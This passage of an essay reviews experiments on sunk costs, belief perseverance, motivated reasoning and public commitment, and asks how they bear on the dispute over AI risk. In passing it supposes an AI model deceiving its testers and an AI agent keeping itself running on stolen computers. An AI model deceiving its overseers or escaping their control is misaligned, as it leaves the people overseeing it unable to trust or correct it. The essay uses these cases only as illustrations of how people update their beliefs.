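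That is a huge difference, but sunk cost may not explain all of it. A million dollars finishes the plane in the first version but only starts it in the second, and a sensible reader might doubt that a million is enough. Researchers have since tried to separate the wish to finish a project from the wish to make past spending worthwhile, which many older experiments mix together.

A 2015 meta-analysis pooled 100 effect sizes from studies that varied how much money people had already spent. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the high-spending group would lean further towards continuing than a random person from the low-spending group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if past spending made no difference. The effect averaged 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, like the theatre tickets, and 0.44 for decisions about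 putting more money into an unfinished project, like the plane, but this difference could be due to chance.

Results varied widely around those averages. The effect weakened over time when people were deciding about using something they had already paid for, much as it did at the theatre, but it was stronger after a long delay when they were deciding whether to continue a project. Older people were less prone to it in decisions about using what they had bought. Familiarity with economics made no significant difference in either kind of decision, so knowing the textbook rule about sunk costs may do little to help people follow it.

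The true average effect may be smaller, because most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, many used students, and researchers may have left null results unpublished. The reviewers calculated how many unpublished null results would reduce the effect to a small one, but that calculation doesn't correct the average for any that exist. Sunk cost is also only one of many possible causes of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), an earlier meta-analysis, surveyed these causes and compared the rival theories.

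Experiments in which people make their own investments don't always find the effect either. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, had participants invest in a project and then decide whether to invest again, and found no standard sunk-cost bias. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, call the effect "empirically elusive". They suspect that the usual test, giving some buyers a discount, may be a poor way to produce it. If so, some of the null results are weak evidence against the effect.

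### Time and effort

People who have long held a view of AI risk have mostly invested time and effort in it rather than money, and it isn't obvious that people treat time and effort as they treat money. Hours spent are harder to keep track of than money spent.

Dilip Soman reported in 2001 that the sunk-cost effect was weaker for time than for money. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), Petrov, Chan and colleagues repeated three of his studies with 821 Americans, after a journal had reviewed their plans. In one study, they also found a difference between time and money, but a smaller one. In another, Soman had found an effect for money and practically none for time (0.32 and 0.02 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). Petrov and colleagues found an effect for both, and it was, if anything, larger for time (0.23 for money and 0.32 for time). Soman had also reported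 that encouraging people to account for time as they do for money strengthened the effect, but this did not replicate. There is therefore no good basis for assuming that people are less influenced by the years of work they have put in than by the money they have spent.

A 2009 paper by Marcus Cunha and Fabio Caldieraro reported that people were less willing to switch to a slightly better product if they had worked harder to choose the first one. Ross Otto failed to replicate this result in three attempts.

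Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, used a simpler test with real prizes. Participants counted letters in blocks of Latin text, and those who did well earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered to swap it, for free, for a ticket with a 20% chance of $10. Of the 268 people who had earned the worse ticket, 23% kept it. To find out how much of this came from owning the ticket, the experimenters gave the same ticket to another 197 people who had done no counting, and 7% of them kept it. The 16-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the effect of working for the ticket, although the counting might also have left people too tired to read the offer properly.

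Otto later helped produce the most favourable evidence for an effect of effort. In *Throwing good effort after bad* (2026), Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues offered people projects, each with a stated chance of success between 40% and 60%. To pursue a project, participants had to solve an arithmetic problem. Sometimes they then learned that the project needed a second problem, and had to decide whether to go on. The paper's fitted model implies that a typical participant in the first experiment, which had 36 people, would accept a project with an even chance of success about 75% of the time if it was new, and about 93% of the time if they had already solved a problem for it. In the second experiment, with 89 people, the figures were 62% and 93%.

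Much of that difference could come from how the task selects decisions. Participants faced a second decision only on projects they had already accepted, so the study compares all first decisions with second decisions made by people who had been willing to do arithmetic a few seconds earlier. Bogdanov and colleagues also compared harder with easier first problems. A hard first problem made people more willing to continue, but only when the next problem was also hard. Selection could explain this result too, because someone who has just accepted a hard problem may already be in the mood for hard problems. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that practice, confidence and the extra time spent might also contribute. Their results make a sunk-effort effect more plausible but don't establish its size.

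### Whether there is one tendency to measure

The standard sunk-cost scenarios appear too unreliable to show which well-known figures in the AI dispute are generally most prone to honouring sunk costs. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025), by psychologists at the University of Wrocław, reports how 395 people answered sets of these scenarios, including the radar-proof plane and a choice between two ski trips. The usual measure of how consistently people answer related questions, called omega, runs from 0 to 1, and researchers normally want at least 0.7. The sets scored between 0.14 and 0.57, and the highest-scoring set contained four versions of the same aeroplane problem.

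Ronayne and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They wrote 18 scenarios about money, time, effort and emotional attachment, kept the eight that worked best together, and found that a single underlying tendency could account for the answers. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because selecting items that go together makes a scale more coherent, while the Wrocław group used the famous scenarios largely unchanged. But most of the literature comes from studies that used those famous scenarios.

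Findings also differ on who is susceptible. In the lottery experiment, people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were less likely to keep the bad ticket, but the abstract reasoning skill that IQ tests measure didn't predict who kept it. Białek and colleagues found no link with puzzle performance in their version of Staw's task, and the Wrocław group found an inconsistent one. These results don't justify assuming that AI researchers are too intelligent to be susceptible, or that someone who sits through a dull play because she paid for it will also stay in a failing research programme.

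### Paying for information

These results mostly concern what people do rather than what they believe, but Arkes and Blumer also found a slight effect on belief. People who had already spent money on the plane gave it a better chance of financial success than people who hadn't. In 2000 Arkes and Laura Hutzel investigated whether this optimism leads people to continue or follows from their decision to do so. When they told participants exactly how likely a project was to succeed, which left little room for wishful thinking, past spending still made people more willing to continue. Participants also gave higher estimates when asked after deciding to invest than before. The optimism looked more like a result of the decision than its cause. If that holds outside the laboratory, each new decision to stay in a field might itself raise people's confidence.

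*Paying is Believing* (Robalo and Sayag, 2013) comes closer to the question that matters for AI risk, which is whether a cost changes how people weigh evidence. In the version of the experiment it describes, 166 students in Amsterdam had to guess which of two states, Left or Right, the computer had picked. They knew that Left had a 40% chance and Right 60%. In some rounds they could see a ball drawn from an urn. The urn held one black ball and four white ones if the state was Left, and three black and two white if it was Right, so a black ball was evidence for Right and a white ball was evidence for Left.

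By Bayes' rule, the probability of Right after a black ball is (0.6 × 0.6)/(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 82%. The probability of Left after a white ball is (0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4), or about 57%.

The students picked a number from 0 to 100 rather than stating a probability. They earned most by picking 20 if the state was Left and 80 if it was Right, so a number close to 20 or 80 showed confidence. One group could see the ball for free. A second could pay 0.3 tokens, worth about 22 euro cents, to see it. A third had to pay the same price whether or not they wanted to see it. The third group matters because people who choose to buy information may be the people who value it most, and forcing everyone to pay removes that difference.

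| Average number picked | After a black ball | After a white ball | Without a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 66.8 | 41.8 | 54.9 |
| Chose to pay | 71.2 | 38.0 | 56.2 |
| Forced to pay | 71.4 | 35.3 | 56.0 |
| Correct by Bayes' rule | 74 | 44 | 58.5 |

Without a ball, the three groups picked similar numbers. With one, those who had paid picked numbers further in the direction the ball indicated. Under the payoff rule, the average picks imply that after a black ball, the free group was about 71% sure of Right and the forced group about 78% sure. After a white ball, they were about 60% and 68% sure of Left, respectively.

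Robalo and Sayag summarised this with a small model. Let the likelihood ratio be how much more probable the ball is under one state than under the other. Then

odds after the ball = (likelihood ratio)^β × odds before the ball

where β is the weight a person gives to the evidence. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has β = 1. Their estimate was 1.19 in the free group, not reliably different from 1. It was 0.55 higher among those who chose to pay and 0.64 higher among those forced to. A ball that cost 22 cents thus counted for about one and a half free balls, though with standard errors of 0.26 and 0.31 the true figure could be much lower or higher.

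The extra weight brought people nearer to the correct answer after a black ball, when the free group had been too cautious. After a white ball the free group had already gone too far, and paying took people further from the correct answer. The published version, *Paying is believing* (Robalo and Sayag, 2018), keeps the main result and stresses that the shift can move beliefs closer to Bayes' rule.

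The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because when the two economists took account of which participants were generally keen to see information, the effect was clear after a white ball but less certain after a black one. They favour the explanation that paying strengthens a familiar habit of judging by resemblance. A black ball looks as if it came from the mostly black urn, and people forget that the other urn has black balls too. They don't think people consciously try to get their money's worth, though paying might also make people concentrate harder on the ball. Francesca Gino reported a similar effect in 2008, when participants followed another person's advice more closely if they had paid for it than if they got it free.

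Suppose our researcher spends two years on an experiment that shows a model deceiving its testers, and a colleague reads the result in an afternoon. If spending years has the same effect as spending cents, the researcher will be more alarmed than the colleague, although both have the same evidence. Likewise, a sceptic who spends two years documenting how slowly hospitals adopt AI would be more reassured than her readers.

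But the effect follows the direction of the evidence. If the researcher's model had behaved honestly throughout, she should end up less worried than her colleague. Robalo and Sayag's students, if anything, gave the new ball too much weight relative to what they already knew, rather than clinging to an earlier opinion, so their result explains overconfidence better than stubbornness. The effect could still entrench a view if people spend years gathering evidence mainly on one side, and the alarmed and the dismissive do tend to study different things.

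### From an hour to a decade

Laboratory experiments can randomly assign people to different levels of past spending, so they are better than any number of biographies for establishing that such spending can influence people at all. Random assignment is impossible in the real dispute, because nobody can send half of a group of young scientists to work on AI risk for ten years, keep everything else the same, and compare the two halves' beliefs.

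These experiments are a poor guide to how large the influence of sunk costs becomes over a career. It could be larger than in the laboratory, because a career is a far larger investment than 22 cents and the participants had no personal ties to the consumer products division. It could also be smaller, because a career gives people thousands of chances to reconsider, and the theatregoers' extra attendance had faded within a season. The finding that the effect grows with delay in unfinished projects seems closer to a research career, but in those studies the sums invested often grew along with the time, so the reviewers couldn't tell which was responsible. Many doubters also leave a field, so those who remain after ten years will be more convinced than those who entered it, even if sunk costs changed no one's mind.

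Professional sport is a rare setting where researchers can study investments that last for years. Staw and Ha Hoang found in 1995 that American basketball teams favoured players they had used an early draft pick on, and Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber largely confirmed this in 1999. Jeff Borland and colleagues looked for the same effect in Australian football and didn't find it. But even in basketball, a coach can see every week how well each player is scoring.

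Success and failure are easy to recognise in these laboratory experiments. Staw's students could see from the accounts that their division was doing badly, and everyone in the lottery experiment could see that a 20% chance of $10 is better than a 10% chance, so the experimenters can call it a mistake to keep the worse ticket. The two camps in the AI dispute disagree about which view of the risk is mistaken, and a person who refuses to change their view may have judged the risk correctly.

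## Laboratory experiments on belief perseverance and identity

Nobody can yet tell which opinions about AI catastrophe are right, but psychologists don't need to know whether a belief is true to detect that people have held on to it for too long. They show people invented evidence, let them form a belief from it, and then tell them it was made up. Anyone who accepts that the evidence was invented should return to their earlier view.

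### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, described two experiments with 204 female students. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told each student that she had done well or badly, which they had decided at random before she began. Afterwards they explained this to her in full, and the students understood and accepted the explanation. Those told they had done well still rated their own ability higher than those told they had done badly. Students who had only watched someone else go through the procedure also kept their false impression of her.

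The students might have had other reasons to feel good or bad at the task, such as how easy it had seemed. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) turned to whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters, a question their participants had hardly any information about. In the second of their two experiments, 60 Stanford undergraduates read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw both men's answers to a risk-taking test. The successful man was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. A third of the students then wrote an explanation of the pattern they had found. These students, and another third who had written nothing, learned that both firefighters were fictitious and that other students had read the reverse.

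Finally, all the students estimated what percentage of successful firefighters' answers on the test would be risky, and made the same estimate for unsuccessful firefighters. The table shows the first figure minus the second, so a positive number means the students believed that risk-takers do better.

| | Read that the risk-taker succeeded | Read that the cautious man succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
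| Never told that the cases were fictitious | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

Fictitious cases are not evidence, so the gap in the lower two rows should be close to zero. But about half of it remained among students who had written nothing, and two thirds among those who had written an explanation. The contrast was larger on two other measures. When students predicted how four new trainees would do, 15% of the gap remained without an explanation and 73% with one. When they predicted answers to new test questions, the figures were 45% and 84%. All of these percentages are rough because each cell had only ten students. Explanation made a reliable difference when Anderson and colleagues combined the three measures, but not on the measure in the table alone.

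The researchers hesitated to call any single student irrational. A made-up case can draw a student's attention to a real danger, such as a firefighter who hangs back while people die, and she may be right to keep that thought after learning the case was fiction. But the students were assigned their stories at random, and the two stories left them with opposite beliefs. Risk-taking can't be both better and worse for firefighters than the students had first thought, so at least one group had moved away from the truth.

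### Why explanations keep beliefs alive

Anderson and colleagues thought that people build an explanation to fit the evidence, but that the explanation, once built, no longer depends on that evidence. A student might reason that good firefighters must be willing to run into burning buildings. Her reasoning doesn't involve the two men in the case studies, so it sounds just as plausible once she knows that they never existed. Nothing in the debriefing prompts her to work out why cautious firefighters might do better. One student who had read about the successful risk-taker warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although half of the participants had just come to believe that it was negative.

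The students' written explanations give some support to this account. In the first experiment, students who wrote down a general principle held on to their belief more firmly after the debriefing than those who only restated which man had taken more risks. In the second experiment, the association was in the same direction but too weak to distinguish from chance.

Many of the best-known people in the AI dispute write explanations for a living. Suppose a researcher reads that a model lied to its testers and publishes an essay on why training with human approval teaches systems to deceive. A year later, the laboratory finds a software fault and withdraws the result. Her argument didn't depend on the details of the test, so it still seems as convincing to her, and she may stay as worried as she was when she had both the argument and the result. She could instead ask how convincing she would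 have found the argument before she saw the result. A critic who compared AI with electric power to explain why a survey found slow AI adoption would have the same problem if the survey turned out to have missed most AI use.

Explaining an event can also make it seem more likely before there is any evidence for it. Ross, Lepper and two colleagues showed in 1977 that people who explained a hypothetical event in someone's life then judged it more likely. Writing a detailed scenario such as "AI 2027" might have the same effect on its writers. "AI 2027" has a second ending, in which humanity survives, and imagining alternatives should help. But superintelligence arrives within a few years in both endings, so writing the second can't have done much to weaken the writers' belief that it will come soon. Narayanan and Kapoor explained at length why AI will spread slowly, so they risk overestimating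 the chance that it will.

Still, an argument may survive the loss of one piece of evidence because the argument is good. Unlike the students in 1980, professional writers also have critics who supply the opposing explanation.

### Attempts at a cure

Ross and colleagues' longer debriefing, which included a description of belief perseverance, generally removed the students' false impressions of themselves. Craig Anderson later found that having people write down why the opposite of their belief might be true also helped.

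Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared three remedies on 366 young adults, most of them in Britain. They again asked about firefighters, using a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means risk-taking makes no difference. The average belief rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after people read an invented study and fell only to 5.10 after they learned it was invented, so about two thirds of the shift remained.

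In a second experiment, Siebert and Siebert (2024), in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, gave 876 British adults under 36 an invented article claiming that companies are more productive when staff work remotely. The pair then withdrew it in the same way. In both experiments they randomly assigned people to one of several tasks after the retraction:

- awareness training, in which people read a description of belief perseverance with an example and a warning
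- counter-explanation, in which people wrote at least three arguments for the opposite claim
- counter-speech, in which people read three arguments against the claim, usually in favour of its opposite
- unrelated questions, as a control.

The results below cover only people whose belief was still clearly above its starting point after the retraction (251 in 2023 and 364 in 2024). "Left over" is how far the belief remained above its starting point at the end, and *d* is the improvement over the control group in standard deviations.

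| | Firefighters: left over | *d* | Remote work: left over | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 1.19 | – | 1.41 | – |
| Awareness training | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Counter-explanation | 0.78 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Counter-speech | −0.12 | 1.36 | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| Awareness training and counter-speech | – | – | 0.11 | 1.45 |

In the first experiment, counter-speech appeared to eliminate the leftover belief completely, but that may be a coincidence. Its three arguments for the opposite conclusion would probably also have moved people who had never seen the invented study, so they may have offset the leftover belief by about the right amount without removing it. Awareness training avoids this problem because it contains no arguments about firefighters or remote work, but its effect was much smaller. Most people finished each experiment in about twenty minutes, so neither experiment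 shows whether the effects of any intervention last.

Learning about belief perseverance will therefore probably help a veteran of the AI debate only modestly. Reading the other camp's best arguments might help her more. But participants in the experiments had no particular reason to distrust whoever supplied the counter-arguments, and people in the AI dispute often distrust each other.

Corrections also work less well on subjects that people already care about. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that false claims about COVID-19 raised reluctance to be vaccinated by 14.3 percentage points, and that reluctance was still 8.4 points higher among people who had received a standard debriefing. Standard debriefing usually worked on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions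 in the two hemispheres. A fuller version combined a detailed fact-check with a box that participants had to tick to affirm that they had seen false information. It improved the accuracy of political beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 1.25. However, ticking the box may make people feel bound to answer the next question consistently, and Clayton and colleagues leave open whether the change was sincere or lasting.

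### Mixed evidence and polarisation

In real disputes there is usually some evidence on each side, and people judge it unevenly. The classic demonstration is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Its subjects were 48 Stanford students, chosen so that half were firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one that it doesn't, together with criticisms of both.

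On a scale from −8 to 8 for how convincing the studies were, students who supported the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence at 1.4 and the other at −1.8. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and 0.1. Such uneven ratings may be reasonable if, as Kelly argues, people look harder at unwelcome evidence and find real flaws in it. But after reading the same two studies, supporters also said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become less favourable, by 1.7.

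Later researchers have largely confirmed the uneven ratings but found only weak support for the growing gap in attitudes. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation on two controversial issues, and also found that attitudes to capital punishment moved apart when people reported their own change. But people may misjudge how much they have changed, and repeat studies that compared attitudes stated before and after the reading did not find the two sides moving apart on average. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence does move people from a moderate position to an extreme one, but infrequently. Some of what earlier researchers had called polarisation was people with no clear opinion adopting a moderate one.

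The 1979 study also lacked a comparison group that had read something else. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, added several such groups. Each of the 686 participants in their version (the corrected count in the paper's *Errata*) read two reports, each of which found deterrence, found the opposite or was inconclusive. The 118 people who read one report on each side responded much like the original students, with supporters saying they had become more supportive and opponents saying they had become more opposed.

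When Guess and Coppock compared people who had read different reports, however, their estimates imply that reading two reports in favour of deterrence, rather than two against it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty disagreed about which studies were good, but their beliefs moved in the same direction by nearly the same amount. Their support for the death penalty itself moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

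Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, although only 11 were individually distinguishable from chance. An average can hide a minority who moved the other way, but corrections seem to rarely backfire on whole groups. Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that did.

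If the AI dispute works similarly, a striking new result should shift both camps' beliefs in the same direction, even if one camp praises the experiment and the other criticises it. Two people could react as differently as LeCun and Gowers did to the Hugging Face attack and still both become slightly more worried. The death penalty results also suggest that evidence changes factual beliefs more easily than the positions those beliefs are supposed to support. A sceptic might accept each new finding about what AI can do and hardly change her view of whether governments should restrain it. That might be reasonable, since her position may rest on other grounds, just as many people oppose executions for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

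### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, theorizes that people judge evidence unevenly on subjects where their group treats an opinion as a sign of loyalty. An ordinary voter's opinion about climate change makes no difference to the climate, but if her friends and colleagues see the "wrong" opinion as disloyal, she may lose their trust or even her job. It then makes sense for her, though not for her country, to read the evidence the way her group expects. Kahan thinks such subjects are rare. Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

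The theory makes a surprising prediction about skill. If people disagree about risks because they misunderstand the science, those who are good with numbers should disagree least. If they are protecting their standing in a group, skill should help them find support for the group's position, and the most skilled should disagree most. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. After measuring how well people handled numbers, they showed some of them results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

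| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

In this trial, people who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who didn't. Of those who used it, 223 out of 298 (75%) improved, compared with 107 out of 128 (84%) of those who didn't. At a glance the cream seems to work, because far more users got better than got worse, and more users than non-users got better. But the groups differ in size, so they have to be compared by proportion.

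Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table showing whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings to make the correct answer fit either liberal or conservative views.

People with high numeracy did much better than others on the skin cream problem. On the handgun ban problem, answers split along political lines, and the split was wider among people with high numeracy. In that group, people whose politics matched the correct answer were about 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics clashed with it, compared with about 25 points among people with low numeracy.

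The evidence has weakened for this result, which has often served as a warning that clever people are better at fooling themselves. That would matter a great deal in a dispute among mathematicians and computer scientists. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues noted in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that the early work came mainly from the United States and concerned gun control. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, then repeated the experiment on a large scale, with an analysis fixed in advance, and did not find good evidence for the effect. People still favoured answers that suited their politics, but this tendency did not grow with numeracy as the theory predicts.

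### Motives and prior beliefs

Even where the pattern appears, identity may not be its cause. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have pointed out that liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe about guns as well as in whom they want to please, and those existing beliefs alone could produce the same answers.

Suppose a liberal has read several studies finding that handgun bans reduce crime. If a quick look at the table suggests that a ban raised crime, she is surprised, checks the arithmetic and sees that her first reading was wrong. If it suggests that the ban worked, she isn't surprised and accepts the wrong answer. A conservative with the opposite beliefs would do the reverse. Only people who are good with numbers gain much from a second look, so the political gap would be widest among them. Kelly's defence of looking harder at unwelcome evidence would apply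 to both the liberal and the conservative.

In three later studies, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured people's existing factual beliefs separately from their politics. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, so those beliefs didn't fully explain its effect. The researchers found no evidence that cognitive skill strengthened the effect of political identity, but it did fairly consistently strengthen the effect of existing beliefs.

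The two influences would be even harder to separate in the AI dispute. A Republican may believe that handgun bans work and remain a Republican, whereas agreeing that AI could kill everyone is most of what puts someone in the alarmed camp. A researcher could get around this by studying a community that people join for other reasons, such as effective altruism, whose members share friends and institutions but can disagree about AI. The researcher could find members who give the same probability of catastrophe, show them flawed studies, and see whether those with closer ties to the community are more forgiving of the alarming ones.

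### From students and voters to AI researchers

None of these experiments tested beliefs about AI, and their participants were mostly students or members of the public. Participants had formed the firefighter beliefs only minutes earlier, from two cases. Someone who has studied AI risk for ten years may be more like the engineer whose belief rests on a hundred tests, and could reasonably change their view very little when a single result is retracted.

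But the students had no money, reputation or friendships at stake in whether firefighters should take risks, and they still held on to what they had read. Belief perseverance therefore doesn't require a personal stake, and a commentator who has never earned anything from AI and belongs to neither camp could find it just as hard to give up the first explanation that convinced her.

Kahan's theory is about citizens whose mistaken opinions don't harm them because those opinions don't affect what happens, so it fits some people in the dispute better than others. The head of a safety team or an adviser to a government can do real damage by being wrong, so they have a stronger reason than most voters to get the answer right. They may also have more to lose by disagreeing with their colleagues, and these experiments don't show which pressure is stronger.

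## Public commitment and failed predictions

The students in those experiments formed their beliefs about firefighters in private, and a week later nobody would have held them to what they had said. People who argue about AI risk in books, interviews and open letters have stated their views publicly. Doody's argument for sticking to a position to protect one's reputation assumes that audiences look down on people who change their minds.

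### How observers judge people who change course

In the best-known recent experiments, observers trusted people more for continuing a doubtful project. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered studies, which recruited 3,888 Americans and analysed answers from the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks. The studies used a story about a nearly finished product, much like Arkes and Blumer's aeroplane problem.

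In the first experiment, 429 people read that the chief executive had either finished the product or cut the company's losses. They rated the executive who carried on higher for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in perceived ability was smaller and could have been due to chance. Readers also thought the persistent executive had a better sense of humour, so part of the effect may just come from a good general impression.

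In the second experiment, each of 602 people was told that another participant, whom the researchers had invented, had chosen to finish the product or abandon it. They could then send this person any share of a small bonus, paid in real money. The experimenters would triple the amount, and the recipient would decide how much to give back. People sent 60% of the bonus to someone who had carried on and 47% to someone who had stopped. By the paper's unrounded figures, those who had carried on were sent 29% more.

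Some of that trust was deserved. In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the choice themselves and then decided what share of any money they would return. Those who carried on returned 35%, and those who stopped returned 31%. But persistence is a poor way to tell whom to trust. The effect was 0.19 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who carried on would return more than a randomly chosen person who stopped only about 55% of the time.

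In the third experiment, telling people that the other player would see their choice made no detectable difference to whether they carried on. If people carry on in order to look good, they should do it more when someone is watching. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them. We would also expect this result if reputation had little to do with their choice.

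Observers seem to care about following through rather than spending itself. In experiments with 2,754 adults, Umphres (*Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, 2020) found that people rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident for adding to an earlier investment. When there was no earlier investment, the pattern reversed.

Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg surveyed 281 published scientists in 2015 and asked them to imagine that other researchers had failed to replicate a scientist's finding. The respondents thought better of the original scientist if he or she admitted to probably being wrong. They also thought a failed replication would damage their own reputation more than it would damage other people's.

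These results can both be right. An executive who cancels a product has gone back on a commitment, whereas a scientist who admits an error is acknowledging something her colleagues can already see. The scientists' answers were also hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as more forgiving than they are. In the AI dispute, fellow researchers may admire a person for changing her mind while donors, readers or voters feel let down.

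### Pledging in advance to change course

A leader may be able to stop a failing project without losing trust if she said beforehand what would make her stop. Kristal and Dorison (2024), in *Precommitment can allow decision makers to maintain trust when de-escalating commitment*, tested this in nine preregistered experiments with 7,759 people. Observers placed more trust in leaders who changed course if those leaders had publicly pledged to do so in response to a specific event. This held for entrepreneurs and established leaders, for consumer products and infrastructure, and for followers as well as outsiders. The pledge improved a leader's perceived integrity less if the promised action was vague or not tied to a concrete event.

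In the McDonough School of Business interview *Research Explores How to Maintain Trust When Pivoting From Failing Projects*, Dorison said that explaining to people why it was correct to stop had been surprisingly ineffective. He also gives the example of a manager who says at the start that she will drop a marketing campaign if sales haven't reached a certain level after three months.

Our researcher in AI safety could make a similar pledge to move half her team to other work if the next three generations of models pass a named test for deception. A sceptic might promise to support licensing of AI companies if an AI agent ever keeps itself running on stolen computers for a month. Either pledge would be more useful than a promise to "follow the evidence", which specifies neither an event nor an action.

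Kristal and Dorison measured how observers react when a leader changes course, not whether a pledge makes leaders more likely to do so. They also found that a pledge made followers seem less confident and motivated at the start of a project. A charity raising money to prevent a catastrophe, or a writer building a readership by dismissing one, might therefore avoid such a pledge for reasons other than closed-mindedness.

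### Stock analysts whose unusual forecasts fail

Stock analysts' forecasts provide a much larger record of what people do after a public prediction fails. Analysts publish estimates of a company's earnings, and the company later announces the real figure. Beshears and Milkman (2011), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, studied 6,202 analysts who covered 3,513 American-listed companies between 1990 and early 2008. Their data included 130,499 cases in which an analyst forecast a company's annual earnings both before and after it reported a quarter's results.

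They give an invented example in which most analysts, including analyst B, expect a company to earn $1.00 a share this quarter. B forecasts $4.00 for the year. Analyst A is more optimistic and forecasts $1.10 for the quarter and $4.40 for the year. The company earns only $0.90. B lowers her forecast for the year to $3.84, taking off the ten cents she missed by and another six cents for the remaining quarters. A takes off the twenty cents she missed by, but only one more cent for the remaining quarters. She has changed her view of the company's future less than B has, even though her error was larger.

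Beshears and Milkman tested whether analysts revise less after a forecast far from the consensus proves wrong. They compared each analyst's revisions for a company with the same analyst's other revisions for that company, so that analysts who are always stubborn could not produce the result. They also controlled for the size of each forecast's error. For every extra dollar of error, analysts who had agreed with the consensus moved their annual forecast about 57 cents in the direction of the news. Those who had been one standard deviation from the consensus, on the wrong side, moved theirs about 38 cents, a third less.

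The effect is smaller than that figure suggests. In the same fitted equation, analysts with unusual forecasts revise slightly more than others after small errors, and revise less only when the error exceeds about 0.17% of the share price. At the average error in the data, 0.19%, the two groups would revise by nearly the same amount. The difference matters mainly after large errors, although analysts who stray far from the consensus in the wrong direction will tend to make those.

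Beshears and Milkman calculated what analysts with unusual forecasts would have predicted if they had responded to new information as strongly as other analysts did. These hypothetical forecasts were closer to the truth than the real ones, so the analysts' stubbornness doesn't seem to have come from knowing something that others didn't. They would have been most accurate if they had responded slightly more than everyone else.

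Clients didn't seem to reward analysts for being stubborn either. Each year, *Institutional Investor* magazine surveys analysts' clients and publishes a list of the best analysts. Being on the list is a good guide to an analyst's pay. A typical analyst who hadn't been on it before had a 4.0% chance of being recognised. For an analyst who was one standard deviation more stubborn than average after unusual forecasts failed, the chance was 3.7%. This penalty is small, but it is evidence against the idea that analysts were protecting their reputations. Beshears and Milkman favour escalation as an explanation, but they allow that analysts may trust their private information too much, stay anchored to their old number or give too little attention to announcements.

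Years of experience made no significant difference, though the average analyst appeared in the data for only about four years. The analysts received a clear correction every three months, with money at stake, and many still responded too little. Anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe, or predicts that there won't be one, can go decades without a correction that clear.

Sometimes an organisation corrects a mistake only when the people who made it leave. Beshears and Milkman describe a study in which Staw and two colleagues followed 132 California banks for nine years in the 1980s. Banks were more likely to set money aside for bad loans and write them off when executives left, but writing off loans did not predict that executives would leave. New executives may see the loans more clearly because they didn't make them. They also have an incentive to report the losses early, while people still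 blame their predecessors.

### Four ways to explain a failed forecast

Political forecasts leave more room for argument than analysts' forecasts, which come with numbers and deadlines. Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked them to look back after the deadlines had passed, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he catalogued the ways they defended beliefs whose predictions had failed. Four of these defenses are especially relevant to AI.

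One defence is that the predicted event nearly happened. Experts who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, in which 49.4% voted for sovereignty. Their defence is good because a small shift in votes would have changed the result. Others had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power and said that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost saved it. That claim is much harder to check because nobody counted how many officers were close to changing sides.

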